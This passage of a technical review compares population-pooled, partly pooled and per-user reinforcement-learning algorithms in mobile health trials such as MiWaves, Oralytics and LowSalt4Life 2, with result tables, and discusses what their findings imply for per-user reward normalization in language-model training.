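Ghosh, Guo and colleagues used the same split into population weights and personal deviations in *reBandit* (2024), the algorithm for MiWaves, an app for people aged 18 to 25 who use cannabis. The app makes two decisions a day for 30 days, and the reward is a score from 0 to 3 for engagement with the app. They ruled out a separate model for each user because 60 decisions per person are too few. They did not compare reBandit with IntelligentPooling because they could not run its published code.

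Their simulator drew 120 users per trial from models of 42 people in an earlier study. They varied how much messages helped and whether frequent messages lowered users' engagement (habituation). The table shows average total reward per user, out of a possible 180, for six of the 15 settings.

| Benefit of messages | Habituation | Random sending | One model for everybody | reBandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
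| Minimal | None | 127.83 | 127.78 | 128.54 |
| Minimal | Weak, half of users | 126.52 | 126.60 | 127.23 |
| Minimal | Strong, half of users | 119.03 | 123.23 | 123.22 |
| Minimal | Strong, all users | 110.29 | 119.60 | 119.55 |
| High | None | 131.05 | 132.21 | 132.25 |
| High | Strong, all users | 115.39 | 121.22 | 121.19 |

The confidence intervals are about ±0.2. reBandit's largest advantage over the single model was 0.76, or 0.6%, in the setting with minimal benefit and no habituation. Ghosh and colleagues consider the users in this setting the most varied, because adding a benefit or habituation pushes users in the same direction. They conclude that partial pooling helps more when users differ more.

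The simulations support that conclusion only weakly. Strong habituation in half of the users should make the population more varied, yet reBandit and the single model were within 0.01 of each other in that setting, whether the benefit of messages was minimal, low or high. Sixty decisions may be too few to learn which users habituate. When all users habituated strongly, both methods easily beat sending messages at random, because sending fewer messages was better for every user.

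*MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the final version, which ran in a trial from March to May 2024. All 122 participants received this version, according to *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), so the trial can't compare ways of pooling. *It felt more real* (Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants generally liked the timing and frequency of the messages.

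### A trial that pooled everybody

Oralytics, an app that prompts people to brush their teeth well, used one model for all participants. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) expected responses to vary between people, but each person would supply only 140 noisy decisions over 70 days. They judged that pooling would reduce noise by more than it added bias, and simulations before the trial supported this.

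The trial ended in July 2024 with 79 participants, 72 of whom had usable data. Trella and colleagues fitted a model to each of the 72 and replayed the trial 500 times with each method.

| Method | Average brushing score (seconds) | Score at the 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | 69.72 | 43.05 |
| One model per user | 69.38 | 43.02 |

Pooling raised the average by a third of a second, about five times the standard error of the difference. It made no detectable difference at the 25th percentile, so there was no sign that the people who brushed worst gained or lost. Some of the differences between models fitted to individuals are probably noise, which should have favored separate learning, but pooling still did better. Trella and colleagues did not test partial pooling, which might have done better than either.

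They also applied the resampling test to the algorithm's predictions. The algorithm had learned that prompts helped in the evening when someone had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. An apparent benefit in the morning, for people who were similar but had received more prompts, was probably due to chance.

### Newer trials

LowSalt4Life 2 prompts people with high blood pressure to open an app when they arrive at a restaurant or grocery store. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes its partly pooled model, which starts each participant at the population's estimates. The app makes only two to four decisions per person each week, so the model has about 16 to 32 from each participant when it first personalizes their prompts after two months. At that point, the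 trial randomly assigns half of the participants who receive prompts to the personalized version and leaves the rest with fixed probabilities. This design can show whether partial pooling beats fixed probabilities, but not whether it beats full pooling or a separate model for each participant.

ADAPT, a trial for cardiac patients planned to start in fall 2026, will give each of about 75 participants their own learner for 36 weeks, with starting estimates from an earlier trial. Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, tested five versions of the learner in a simulator built from data on 28 earlier participants. The standard version did no better than sending prompts at random. The only version that did better divided each weekly reward among the 12 decisions before it, and its gain was small unless prompts had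 a strong effect. This suggests that good starting estimates may not be enough when each person supplies only one main outcome a week, although the simulations did not include a learner that shares data among current participants.

### A baseline for health prompts

One health algorithm comes close to the baselines used in training language models. Let A be 1 if the app sends a prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and let π be the probability of sending. Huch, Golbus and colleagues (2023), in *RoME*, build on an estimator that multiplies the reward R by A − π, which averages to zero:

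E[(A − π) · R] = π(1 − π) × (effect of the prompt)

Each person's usual activity level cancels out. For a policy with two actions, A − π is the score function for the log-odds, so multiplying it by the reward gives the REINFORCE update.

RoME reduces noise by subtracting a predicted reward from R, as a baseline does. Huch and colleagues fit the predictor either on other users' data alone or, if the noise is independent over time, on the same user's other decisions as well. Both options leave the estimated effect correct on average, but Huch and colleagues expect the second to be less noisy because the predictor can learn how users differ. Pooled and user-specific means involve the same trade-off. RoME shrinks only the effect of the prompt, which has a shared part, a personal part and a part that changes over time.

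### What carries over to language models

People join the trials at different times, so the amount of data per person is uneven. A partly pooled learner adapts to each newcomer gradually, and a trainer could adjust a new user's reward mean and standard deviation in the same way. The trials also show that an algorithm can re-estimate the variance between users while it runs, even with a few dozen people.

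People's responses also change over time. Tomkins and colleagues added a deviation for time to IntelligentPooling so that recent data would get more weight. They simulated users who began to respond badly to prompts in their seventh week. In the tenth week, the new version sent prompts 30% of the time to the first users to enroll and 6% of the time to the last. A single model for all users sent prompts to the same two groups 62% and 44% of the time. Language-model rewards drift mainly because the policy improves, but a time effect shared by all users could track that too.

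Keeping separate records for each user also creates a risk of mixing users up. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues report that on the first day of the MiWaves trial, staff removed some fraudulent participants without updating the algorithm's list, and one participant received a decision meant for another. The same mistake in a trainer would normalize one user's rewards with another's statistics.

The measured benefits of partial pooling carry over less well to reward normalization. In these trials, the app uses the shrunken weights to choose its actions, so an error in them can send a user the wrong prompts, whereas an error in a language model's baseline mostly adds noise. The results are therefore better evidence about user-specific weights in a reward model than about normalization. Also, most of the rewards are steps, seconds or app use, which don't depend on how a person uses a rating scale.

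None of these algorithms divides a user's rewards by their standard deviation. reBandit comes closest by subtracting a penalty for each message in proportion to the standard deviation of that user's rewards. It doesn't shrink this standard deviation, so a user whose first few rewards are identical has a penalty of zero.

Most of these apps choose between two actions, and each user usually experiences both many times. A language model rarely gives the same user the same long answer twice, so a trainer has to infer the user's response to each answer from features that answers share.
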